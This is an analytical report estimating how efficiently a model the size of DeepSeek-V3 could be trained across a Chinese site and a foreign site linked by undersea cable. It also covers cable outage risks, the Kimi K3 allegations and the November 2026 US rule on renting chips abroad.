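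Experts thought that a commercial ship had probably caused the September 2025 cuts too. Fortune (2025) reported failures of SMW4 and IMEWE near Jeddah. Gulf News's list of Red Sea faults gave an initial repair estimate of two to six weeks, but the work took much longer.

Cable cuts in the Red Sea could break a line from China to Saudi Arabia's west coast. A line to Fujairah would stay intact because it reaches the UAE before the cables enter the Red Sea. Even so, the September cuts slowed connections for customers of both main UAE operators (Alomar, 2025, *Middle East internet slowdowns could last months after Red Sea cable damage*). When operators lose their routes to Europe, they move that traffic onto other cables, which can congest shared links far from the break. Reserved capacity on an undamaged cable would give a customer some protection from this congestion.

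Since early 2026, datacenters and cables on the Gulf side of Arabia have also been under threat. By March, fighting had damaged datacenters in the UAE and Bahrain, and such attacks endanger a rented site more directly than a cut cable does. All the cables through the Strait of Hormuz run close together in Omani waters because of longstanding difficulties with Iran. The company that repairs cables in the Gulf had only one of its five ships there at the time, so repairs would depend on that ship if the strait were impassable.

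In October, officials said Iran had detailed plans to attack undersea cables in the Gulf if the war resumed, according to CNA's *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Repairs after any cut could take a long time, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran's threat to Gulf undersea cables* (2026). Fujairah is outside the strait, which reduces this risk for the UAE, but the land link from Fujairah to a datacenter could also be attacked.

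New cables are unlikely to help soon. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Meta Delay Red Sea Cables as Security Risks Rattle Plans* (2025) reported that the southern Red Sea section of 2Africa, a cable that Meta and its partners are building around Africa, was still unfinished in November 2025. SeaMeWe-6 was meant to avoid the Red Sea by running through the Gulf to Bahrain and then across Saudi Arabia, but Mauldin expected the fighting to delay that route too.

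The routes to Southeast Asia avoid both conflict zones, but accidents and earthquakes can still damage the cables. In December 2006 an earthquake off southern Taiwan broke nine cables, and 11 ships took 49 days to repair them. In early 2023 all five of Vietnam's submarine cables had faults at the same time, including AAE-1 and the Asia Pacific Gateway. However, there are more cables to Southeast Asia than to the Gulf, and there are also land routes.

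Even a repair time of a few weeks is long compared with a training run of two or three months. A customer who leases one wavelength on one cable loses the whole link when that cable breaks, unless the contract includes a backup on another route. The backup also needs enough bandwidth. If the 405-billion-parameter run fell back from 10 gigabits per second to 1, with 16-bit updates and blocking syncs every 100 steps, its utilization would drop from 80% to 29%. At that level, two equal sites together would do less work than one site training alone.

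## A worked estimate for a run split between China and a foreign site

Suppose a developer trains a model of 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, with one copy at a site in southern China and another at an equally large site in Southeast Asia or the Gulf. The copies sync every 100 training steps over a leased line of 10 gigabits per second. In the central estimate, the two sites together do 77% of the work that the same chips would do at a single location, or about as much as 1.5 of these sites. Across plausible inputs, that percentage ranges from just under 60% to 98%. It depends heavily on the speed of the line and the number of chips, and very little on whether the foreign site is in Southeast Asia or the Gulf.

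Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 trained for about 235,000 steps of 63 million tokens each, and Charles and colleagues put each step at 20 seconds. Without any waiting, the run would take 54 days. The copies would train separately for 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) at a time and sync about 2,350 times.

Finishing each step in 20 seconds would take about 1,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 600 at each site, which is a small run for a leading developer. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so one step takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The chip count also assumes, as Charles and colleagues do, that chips reach 60% of their peak speed.

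### Waiting for the transfer

With two sites, each sends one complete outer update per sync. If the chips stop until the transfer is over, utilization is 2,000 seconds divided by 2,000 seconds plus the transfer time:

| Bits per weight | Data each way | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10,736 Gbit | 16% | 65% | 95% |
| 8 | 5,368 Gbit | 27% | 79% | 97% |
| 4 | 2,684 Gbit | 43% | 88% | 99% |

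At 4 bits, a sync takes about 4.5 minutes on a 10-gigabit line and 45 minutes on a 1-gigabit line. On the slower line, the chips are idle for longer than they train, so the two sites together complete less training than one site would alone.

All of these figures depend on a single ratio, the transfer time divided by the computing time:

$$\rho = \frac{b \times N}{B \times H \times t}, \qquad \text{utilization} = \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

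Here b is the number of bits per weight, N the number of weights, B the bandwidth, H the number of steps between syncs and t the length of a step. With 4 bits per weight and 10 gigabits per second, ρ is 0.134. Doubling the model's size has the same effect on ρ as halving the bandwidth, the number of steps between syncs or the step time.

Published results fit this formula fairly well. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, utilization over links of 100 megabits per second rose from 36% to 74% when the interval went from 100 steps to 500. This means ρ fell from 1.78 to 0.35, almost exactly a fifth of its earlier value. In Charles and colleagues' simulations, the 671-billion-parameter model needs 4.3 gigabits per second for 50% utilization and 72 for 95%. At 16 bits per weight, the formula gives 44% and 93% for those speeds, so it slightly underestimates utilization.

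Poor software could make the syncs longer. Charles and colleagues base their idealized formula for transfer times on an exchange that runs through every chip at both datacenters, without first combining results inside each site. With hundreds of chips, this sends almost twice as much data over the long-distance line. Utilization at 4 bits and 10 gigabits per second would fall from 88% to 79%.

The sites also need time to combine the updates after they arrive. Jaghouar and colleagues report 5 to 10 seconds for this work in INTELLECT-1. In the much larger Di-PS run in China, it took 110 seconds. Adding 110 seconds to every sync in this estimate would lower utilization from 88% to 84%.

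### Round trips to Southeast Asia and the Gulf

A sync needs a few round trips as well as the transfer itself. The next table allows for ten, using the times that Zenlayer measured from Hong Kong on its private network:

| Foreign site | One round trip | Ten round trips | Utilization at 10 Gbit/s | Utilization at 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latency | 0 | 0 | 88.17% | 98.68% |
| Singapore or Johor | 30 ms | 0.3 s | 88.16% | 98.66% |
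| Dubai | 104 ms | 1.0 s | 88.13% | 98.63% |
| Riyadh | 145 ms | 1.5 s | 88.11% | 98.61% |

Moving the foreign site from Singapore to Dubai adds 0.03 percentage points to the penalty, while slow software for combining the updates would add more than a hundred times as much.

Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil's warning about distance applies to ordinary training, not to a run that syncs about once every half hour. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, he points out that data in fibre moves at only two-thirds of the speed of light, which limits training at larger distances.

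Distance matters more if the software handles the connection badly. If it sent the update in 1,000 pieces and waited for a reply after each one, the round trips would add 30 seconds to each sync with Singapore and 104 seconds to each sync with Dubai. Utilization would be 87% with Singapore and 84% with Dubai.

Packet loss could widen the gap. If a line loses one packet in a million, about 35 classic TCP connections can carry 10 gigabits per second at a round trip of 40 milliseconds. At 150 milliseconds, the same connections carry only 2.7 gigabits per second, and utilization falls to 67%. Adding connections would fix this, but a set-up that worked well to Singapore could perform poorly to the Gulf until someone adjusted it.

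The two regions would also differ if the sites exchanged gradients at every step, which Epoch AI considers feasible on purpose-built fibre. If the chips had to wait for ten round trips in every 20-second step, they would lose 1.5% of their time with a foreign site in Singapore and 5% with one in Dubai.

### Training during the transfer

On a 10-gigabit-per-second line, overlapped syncs could remove nearly all of the waiting. Google's four-region run overlapped its syncs by cutting the model into 24 pieces and sending one after every step. On that schedule, the whole 671-billion-parameter model crosses the line every 24 steps, or 480 seconds. At 4 bits per weight, this requires 2,684 gigabits / 480 seconds, or about 5.6 gigabits per second.

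The line needs some spare capacity because the pieces are not all the same size. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's method of dividing the model can leave the largest piece up to a third bigger than in the best possible division. If that happened here, the peak would be about 7.5 gigabits per second, which the line can still carry. Each piece is due back at the copies after two steps, or 40 seconds, so a round trip of a tenth of a second makes no difference.

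A slower line can carry the updates if each piece syncs less often. Spreading one complete update over 100 steps takes 1.3 gigabits per second. A 1-gigabit line would be slightly too slow for that, but utilization would still be 75%, compared with 43% for blocking syncs. With 135 steps between syncs, the chips would not have to wait.

Overlap makes updates arrive late, which harms quality. For delays of up to ten steps, the small-model tests by Douillard and colleagues suggest that about 4% more compute would make up for this. On a 10-gigabit line, overlap raises utilization from 88% to 100%, which increases the computing done by 13% and so outweighs the 4% penalty. On a 100-gigabit line, overlap would add only about 1%, and simple blocking syncs might do just as well.

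### The combined estimate

The estimate multiplies compute utilization by the quality factor and the hardware factor, as in the first section. The next table gives the inputs. "Low" and "high" refer to the total, so the low estimate combines all the unfavourable inputs.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and number of steps | 671 billion; 235,000 | same | same | Assumed, copied from DeepSeek-V3 |
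| Step time | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s | Simulated |
| Sync | Every 100 steps, blocking | Every 100 steps, blocking | Every 24 steps, overlapped | Assumed |
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | Assumed |
| Speed of the line | 5 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | Assumed |
| Round trip to Singapore | 30 ms | 30 ms | 30 ms | Measured |
| Round trip to Dubai | 104 ms | 104 ms | 104 ms | Measured |
| Extra compute for quality | 18% | 9% | None | Measured on small models; 18% comes from a fitted formula and 9% is assumed |
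| Hardware penalty | 10% | 5% | 2% | Assumed |
| Line out of service, Southeast Asia | 5 days | None | None | Assumed |
| Line out of service, Gulf | 21 days | None | None | Assumed |

**Line speed.** The low estimate assumes that a 10-gigabit line delivers only half its capacity throughout the run. In INTELLECT-1, only some global syncs took twice as long as the median.

**Quality.** The range for two copies comes from the controlled tests by Google and others. The high estimate of no penalty has some direct support, because Douillard and colleagues found none with two copies, 100 steps between syncs, 4-bit updates and overlap. But their model had only 1 billion parameters. The central estimate of 9% is the middle of the range. It leaves some room for the effects of 4-bit rounding, which took about 2% more compute to offset in Google's test.

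**Hardware.** The central estimate is a 5% penalty, because the newest cluster in the Di-PS run lost about that share of its time to breakdowns. Two sites would lose roughly 10% if one needed 12 seconds per step, the other needed 10, and nobody adjusted their shares of the batch.

The central total is 0.882 × (1/1.09) × 0.95, or 0.77. The next table also gives the time each run would take to reach the same evaluation loss. Training would take 54 days with all the chips at one site, and 109 days with the chips of only one of the two sites.

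| Foreign site | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia, share of raw compute | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| Southeast Asia, length of run | 91 days | 71 days | 56 days |
| Gulf, share of raw compute | 58% | 77% | 98% |
| Gulf, length of run | 94 days | 71 days | 56 days |

Neither extreme is likely, because everything would have to go well or badly at once. With overlap and the other central inputs, the total is 87%, or 84% if late updates waste another 4% of compute. A skilled team with a reliable 10-gigabit line could reasonably expect 75 to 90% on a run of this size.

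### What changes the estimate most

The next table changes one input of the central case at a time.

| Change | Utilization | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None (central case) | 88% | 77% |
| 1 Gbit/s line | 43% | 37% |
| 100 Gbit/s line | 99% | 86% |
| 16-bit updates | 65% | 57% |
| Overlapped syncs every 24 steps | 100% | 87% |
| No quality penalty | 88% | 84% |
| 18% more compute for quality | 88% | 71% |
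| 2% hardware penalty | 88% | 79% |
| 10% hardware penalty | 88% | 73% |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, 20-second steps | 64% | 56% |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, 7.4-second steps | 40% | 35% |
| 10-second steps | 79% | 69% |
| 2-second steps | 43% | 37% |
| 300 steps between syncs, same quality | 96% | 83% |
| Three sites | 85% | 70% |
| Four sites | 83% | 66% |

The total depends most on the speed of the line and the step time. Cutting either to a tenth of its value lowers the total by 40 percentage points. Varying the quality penalty across its full range changes the total by 13 points, and doing the same with the hardware penalty changes it by 6 or 7.

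Faster chips, or more chips working on the same batch, shorten the time between syncs. With 12,000 H100s instead of 1,200, a step would take 2 seconds, and the two sites together would do less work than one site alone. Blocking syncs would need a 100-gigabit-per-second line to bring utilization back to 88%. Overlapped syncs would need 56 gigabits per second on Google's 24-step schedule, or 13 if each piece synced every 100 steps.

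A larger batch would lengthen the steps again, but Charles and colleagues did not test DiLoCo with batches as large as DeepSeek-V3's. Slower chips would also lengthen the steps. If the chips reached 40% of peak speed instead of 60%, a step would take 30 seconds and total efficiency would rise to 80%. The run would still take longer than at 60% of peak speed, because the efficiency figure compares the two sites with the same chips in one place.

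For **a model with 2.8 trillion parameters**, each update at 4 bits per weight would be 11,200 gigabits, about four times as large as before. If a step still took 20 seconds, the total would fall to 56%. The 20 seconds is an assumption, because the real step time would depend on the batch, the number of chips and how much of the model each token uses.

Epoch AI has worked out how step time and update size normally change as models grow. A developer who makes a model n times larger usually trains it on n times as many tokens, which takes n² times the compute, so the cluster must be n² times as fast to finish in the same time. But the work in each step grows only by a factor of about n^1.3, because the batch grows more slowly than the dataset. Each step therefore becomes shorter by a factor of n^0.7, while the update becomes n times larger.

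Going from 671 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters makes n about 4.2, which shortens the step from 20 seconds to 7.4. The total is then 35%, well below what one site could do alone. Restoring the original 88% utilization would take a line of about 113 gigabits per second, 11 times the original speed. The rule is for models that use all their weights for every token, so it is only a rough guide for mixture-of-experts models.

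Tripling the interval to 300 steps would raise utilization from 88% to 96%. That is worth doing only if making up for any loss of quality takes less than about 9% more compute. On a 1-gigabit line, the threshold is 62%, so a longer interval makes more sense there.

The tests described earlier gave conflicting results on how much quality drops with longer intervals, so a developer with a 10-gigabit line has little reason to take the risk.

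**More sites.** Compared with a two-site run, each site sends a third more data with three sites and 50% more with four. The formula fitted to Google's tests implies that reaching the same quality takes 30% more compute with three copies and 39% more with four. The table uses half of those percentages, as the central case does for two copies. It also assumes that the batch grows with the number of sites, so each step still takes 20 seconds.

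Three equal sites would then do the work of 2.1 sites, and four would do the work of 2.6, so each extra site adds only a little more than half of its own compute. Two Chinese sites linked by fast fibre could avoid some of this loss by jointly training a single copy of the model, leaving only two copies in a three-site run.

**Unequal sites.** A foreign site has to be large enough to make up for the losses it causes at the Chinese site. If the foreign site has s times the compute of the Chinese one, splitting the run helps only when

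$$\text{total} \times (1 + s) > 1$$

At 77%, s must be more than 0.30 for the split run to be faster than the Chinese site alone. A foreign site a quarter the size of the Chinese one would slow the run, because the chips in China would lose more time than the foreign chips added. With overlap and a total of 87%, the threshold falls to 0.15. In the low estimate for Southeast Asia, it is about two-thirds.

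These thresholds may be too strict, because the quality penalty could be smaller when one copy of the model does most of the training. Nobody has published a controlled test of that. The developer would have to divide the batch in proportion to each site's speed. With equal shares and one site half as fast, the two sites would deliver only 67% of their combined capacity.

Another problem is that under Google's rule for weighting updates, a site that is half as fast and gets half as much text per step would do a third of the work but contribute only a fifth of the averaged update.

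### If the cable breaks

When the line fails, the Chinese site can keep training alone, at 50% of the combined raw compute instead of 77%. In the central case, a 5-day break would lengthen the run by about 2 days and a 3-week break by about 7 days. If the software stopped both sites until the line was repaired, the run would lose the full 5 or 21 days.

The two sites could instead keep training separately and merge their copies after the repair. But at 20 seconds a step, 5 days is 21,600 steps, and the longest interval between merges in the controlled tests described earlier was 1,000 steps. The copies might differ too much by then to average.

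A slow backup line helps only if the developer changes the sync schedule. At 1 gigabit per second, lengthening the interval between syncs to 300 steps would raise the total from 37% to 60%, not counting any extra loss of quality. Overlapped syncs every 100 steps would raise it to 65%.

After a long break, the foreign site needs the current weights and the optimizer's two running averages, which makes three numbers per weight. At 16 bits per number, that is about 32,000 gigabits, which takes 54 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. In Google's system, the other copies can continue for only one sync cycle during such a transfer, and a cycle here would be 8 minutes. The Chinese site would therefore have to pause for most of an hour, a tiny part of a two-month run.

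Losing half the run at once could also destabilize training, as the loss of 4 out of 12 nodes did in INTELLECT-1. In one Google test with two copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, simulated failures cut useful work to 70% of normal, but the average score fell only from 55.1% to 54.4% on text tests and from 36.8% to 35.8% on vision tests. Those interruptions were much shorter than a cable repair, however.

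Outages are the main difference between the two regions. The low estimate for the Gulf includes 21 days of outage, the same as the repair time of the PEACE cable in 2025. That cut was in the Red Sea, which a line to the UAE can avoid, but a cut elsewhere on the route could also take weeks to repair. In Southeast Asia, a customer has a better chance of moving to another line within days.

The Gulf site itself also faces a greater risk of attack. If the developer lost it permanently after 30 days, the Chinese site would need about 63 more days to finish, for a total of 93 days, compared with 109 if it had worked alone from the start. A developer with most of its chips abroad would be much worse off. If the Chinese site had only a quarter of the compute, any break would slow the run to 25% of the combined capacity.

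### Inputs beyond the range of the tests

The model in this estimate is far larger than any in the controlled tests, so its quality penalty is an extrapolation. It has 67 times as many parameters as the largest model in Google's comparison of two copies, which had 10 billion. The penalty shrank as models grew in that study, but the Meta and Mila study did not find the same trend for two copies.

DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network, called experts. An extra term in the training loss normally spreads tokens evenly among the experts. In a split run, each copy can balance only its own share of the text, so the copies could come to use the experts differently. Google tested this with eight copies of a model that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token. The model trained this way averaged 67.9% on text tests and 55.1% on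 vision tests, compared with 68.4% and 54.9% for data-parallel training. These results suggest no serious problem, but DeepSeek-V3 uses 13 times as many parameters per token.

The estimate depends heavily on using 4-bit updates. With 16-bit updates, the central total would fall to 57%. Google's evidence for 4-bit updates comes from a 2-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on text tests barely changed, but its vision score fell from 36.6% to 34.4%. Most of that drop came from one exam, so it may be noise. If a larger model needed 8-bit updates, the central total would be 69%.

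The 10-gigabit line is an assumption too. Providers sell lines of that speed, but none of the training runs described so far used a leased line between mainland China and another country. A line that averaged 5 gigabits per second would reduce efficiency as much as switching to 8-bit updates.

Finally, multiplying the factors is valid only if the penalties are independent. Late updates, coarse rounding and mixing chips from different makers might each do little harm alone but more in combination. No published test combines late updates and coarse rounding with Huawei chips at one site and Nvidia chips at the other.

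## Kimi K3 and the choice to train entirely abroad

A developer who can rent a large enough site abroad can train the whole model there on a fast local network instead of splitting the run, with no long-distance syncs and no copies to average. In July 2026 a White House official accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, shortly before the accusation.

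Under the previous section's central estimate, a training run for a model that large, split between sites over a 10-gigabit line, would achieve only 35 to 56% of its raw compute, so a single site would have been the obvious choice. Since November 2026, however, new US rules have made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent large sites abroad.

### What is known about Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation on X on 22 July. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, although Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios.

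Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied the next day. He credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and international cooperation, and objected to politicizing technology and trade. In the remarks that the Chinese magazine Caijing quoted in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), Lin neither confirmed nor denied that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand.

*Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence for this was lacking. The dispute has no bearing on where Kimi K3 was trained.

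Kratsios's claim about Thailand is narrower than many retellings of it. He wrote "likely", which Caijing's summary omits. The passage refers to Moonshot's models in general and doesn't give the number of chips, any dates, or the location of the servers that the company allegedly acquired. Moonshot may have trained all or part of K3 in Thailand, or used the chips there for something else. K3 is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed example of training entirely abroad.

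### Training abroad and serving users from China

Several people in the datacenter business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now train abroad and run the finished models at home. The Chinese name for this practice, 外训内推, means roughly "train outside, infer inside". Training needs the best chips, which are scarce in China. Answering users' questions is less demanding, so companies can do it with the chips they have there.

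This arrangement needs very little long-distance bandwidth. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's uses about 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 4 bytes per token, sending the text abroad once over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes 13 hours, and bringing the finished weights home takes 18 minutes at 16 bits per weight. Transfers for the split run in the previous section would take about 175 hours in each direction, even with 4-bit updates. K3's weights are about four times as large as DeepSeek-V3's but would still take only 75 minutes to send.

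Public reports show that Chinese companies want capacity in Southeast Asia, but they seldom identify the models trained there. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted datacenter capacity rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to figures quoted by Caijing. Not all of that is for Chinese customers. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Thailand this year approved a project by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to add servers at a total cost of about $24.8 billion. The cloud divisions of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also offer AI computing there. ByteDance could use its servers both to train models and to run TikTok for customers in the region.

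The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) gives more direct evidence of demand. In early November, a large Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to reserve Nvidia chips abroad, and some companies had already contacted datacenter operators. They feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would lead the US to restrict remote access. None of these reports describes a Chinese model trained in the Gulf.

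### When a second site helps

Suppose a developer has two sites, and the smaller one holds a share q of their combined compute. The larger site alone can use 1 − q of the total. If both sites train the model together at a combined efficiency of e, they use e of the total. Splitting the run is faster only if

$$e > 1 - q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > 1 - e$$

This is the previous section's condition for unequal sites, restated in terms of total compute. The next table gives the speed of a split run relative to the larger site training alone:

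| Combined efficiency | Share the smaller site must exceed | Smaller site has 20% | Smaller site has 35% | Two equal sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.13 times | 1.38 times | 1.80 times |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.94 times | 1.15 times | 1.50 times |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.63 times | 0.77 times | 1.00 times |

At an efficiency of 0.5, splitting never helps, because the smaller of two sites cannot hold more than half of the total.

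For a model the size of K3, whether adding a smaller second site helps depends on the bandwidth between the sites. At 10 gigabits per second, the smaller site would need more than 44% of the combined compute if training steps took 20 seconds, and no split would help if they took 7.4 seconds. At 100 gigabits per second, with the other central assumptions unchanged, efficiency rises to between 76% and 83%, and a smaller site with a quarter of the combined compute would be just large enough to help.

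The rule compares only speed and leaves out the engineers' time and the cost of renting the second site and the line, so a developer would want a margin above the threshold. It also assumes that efficiency doesn't change with the number of chips.

### Giving each site its own job

A developer can also use both sites without splitting the training run. The larger site can train the model while the smaller one does other useful work, with no penalty from the distance between them.

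Take two sites with 65 and 35 units of compute, and an efficiency of 0.75. The larger site alone trains at a rate of 65, and the two together train at 75. The smaller site's 35 units have added only 10 to the run. On a separate job they would do 35 units of work, or 3.5 times as much. In general, the fraction of the smaller site's compute that actually speeds up the run is

$$1 - \frac{1-e}{q}$$

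With two equal sites at the same efficiency, this figure is 50%. At an efficiency of 0.9, it is 71% for the 35-unit site and 80% for equal sites. Splitting is better only if the developer values faster training more than the other work the smaller site could do.

Most developers have plenty of other work, such as serving users, testing new ideas on small models and preparing training data. In reinforcement learning, one site can also generate the answers while the other trains the model, which slows training by only a few percent. Splitting a training run across two sites makes most sense when a developer urgently needs one very large model, neither site is big enough to train it in time, and the two are similar in size.

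Training entirely abroad has a different weakness, because the run stops if regulators or broken cables cut off the foreign site. Sending copies of the weights home would save the progress, but the home site might be too small to finish the run.

### US rules on buying and renting chips

US export law has long treated buying a chip and renting time on one differently. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receives them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, repeated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains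 that the guidance did not require legitimate datacenter operators to stop using chips they had already installed.

For nearly twenty years the official US position was that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In August 2026 Caijing described remote rental in Southeast Asia as mostly legal, except for customers on US blacklists, customers who hid their identity behind shell companies or false documents, and anyone who smuggled the chips into China.

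On that reading, Kratsios's two claims about Moonshot have different legal implications. Acquiring GB300 servers would have required a licence, but using someone else's in Thailand might not have. Kratsios maintained that Moonshot had broken export rules. BIS has since taken a stricter view of rentals, including past ones, a position that the law firm Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

### The November 2026 rule

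BIS closed much of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using datacenters in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details.

Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a datacenter providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, or in any other country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and covers chips already abroad if someone later transfers them or changes their use.

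"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so the threshold is 200 chips, or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

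A foreign site with 600 H100s, the number per site in the previous section's estimate, would fall below the threshold if it counted alone. But the rule adds together "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share work as a unified whole, so a customer could not stay below the limit by renting several small sites and joining them in one run. It is less clear whether a site in China would count toward the total. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the method of adding up sites in their comments on the rule, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

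Datacenters that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators who want to buy more American chips. Some training runs already under way could finish within the 90 days.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule exempts qualifying customers with US headquarters from this requirement only, so an American cloud company would still have to comply with the limit on serving Chinese customers.

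### Nvidia's pause and the bill in Congress

Within days, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Dell and Supermicro told buyers about the halt. It was unclear whether shipments would resume once the companies had worked out how to comply, but an industry insider told Yicai Global that the halt was temporary.

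Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. At present, BIS has to tie its controls to the export or transfer of a chip, or to a change in its use.

The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version, but the bill was still before the Senate in August, and no later report shows that it has passed. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that in mid-November lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill.

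### Terms for the Gulf states

The Gulf states have negotiated large deals for access to American chips. In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy chips with the combined computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

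Each authorization covers about 175 times as much compute as the new threshold for Chinese customers. The Gulf could therefore have very large sites, but a Chinese developer could rent only a tiny part of one before a licence was required. The November rule also restored earlier licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The threshold applies worldwide, so a developer could not avoid it by moving from Malaysia to the Gulf.

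### How the rules change the case for splitting

Restrictions on foreign sites can first strengthen the case for a split and then weaken it. When the foreign site is much larger, the developer should train there alone. If it stops growing while the home site expands, the two become similar in size and a split can be worthwhile. If it then shrinks further, the developer should train at home. The next table illustrates this with arbitrary units of compute and an efficiency of 75%:

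| Home site | Foreign site | Smaller site's share | Larger site alone | Split run | Fastest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20% | 80 | 75 | Train abroad |
| 60 | 80 | 43% | 80 | 105 | Split |
| 60 | 30 | 33% | 60 | 67.5 | Split, by a small margin |
| 60 | 10 | 14% | 60 | 52.5 | Train at home |

Nvidia's pause and the licence requirement for five countries mostly stop foreign sites from growing. Chips already there keep working, so these measures alone would move a developer from the first row toward the second.

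The limit on serving Chinese customers has a much stronger effect, because it shrinks the part of the foreign site that the developer can use without a licence. The nine clusters in the Chinese Di-PS run had a combined peak speed equal to about 3,300 H100s, if their published speeds are for 16-bit numbers. If a foreign site at the threshold, with about 760 H100s, were added, it would provide 19% of the total. Splitting the training would then help only if its efficiency were above 81%, and the central estimate is 77%. The foreign site would be even less useful if the home site were larger.

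If BIS grants many licences, foreign sites could remain large enough for complete training runs. The Remote Access Security Act would reduce the foreign capacity available for training if BIS used its new powers strictly, because those powers could cover chips that operators installed years ago and never transfer.

Another US rule could allow a larger home site. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H100's successor, the H200, but not the GB300 (Federal Register, 2026). Among other conditions, the exporter must certify that the US has enough supply. Chinese-headquartered companies outside China still face presumed denial. If BIS approved large numbers of these chips, Chinese developers would have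 less reason to train abroad. Splitting training between home and abroad would also be simpler, because both sites could use Nvidia chips and software.

China's own chips could have the same effect on the size of home sites. Caijing reports that China had 2,185 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June, spread over many regions, and that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips opened in July. But experts told the magazine that ordinary capacity was plentiful while the high-end capacity needed for very large models remained scarce. The national total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute one developer can use in a single run.

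### Governments and companies

Washington is tightening control of chip rental while showing some willingness to sell chips to China directly. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that the November rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, and came days before President Trump met President Xi. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Beijing objects to the politicization of technology and promotes domestic chips, but Caijing's account gives no Chinese government position on whether companies should train abroad.

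Host governments have tried to do business with both sides. Wen writes that Southeast Asia's professed neutrality attracted American and Chinese investment. Singapore responded cautiously to the new rule, with two ministries saying they were studying its details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

Datacenter companies have more immediate problems with financing. Banks suspended $500 million of credit for a project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). Lenders also delayed extending loans to a company with a Malaysian datacenter and many Chinese customers, Yicai Global reports. Chen Jingwei, a datacenter expert interviewed by Yicai Global, expects operators in the region to look for other customers or turn to alternative chips, including Chinese ones that still need time to mature.

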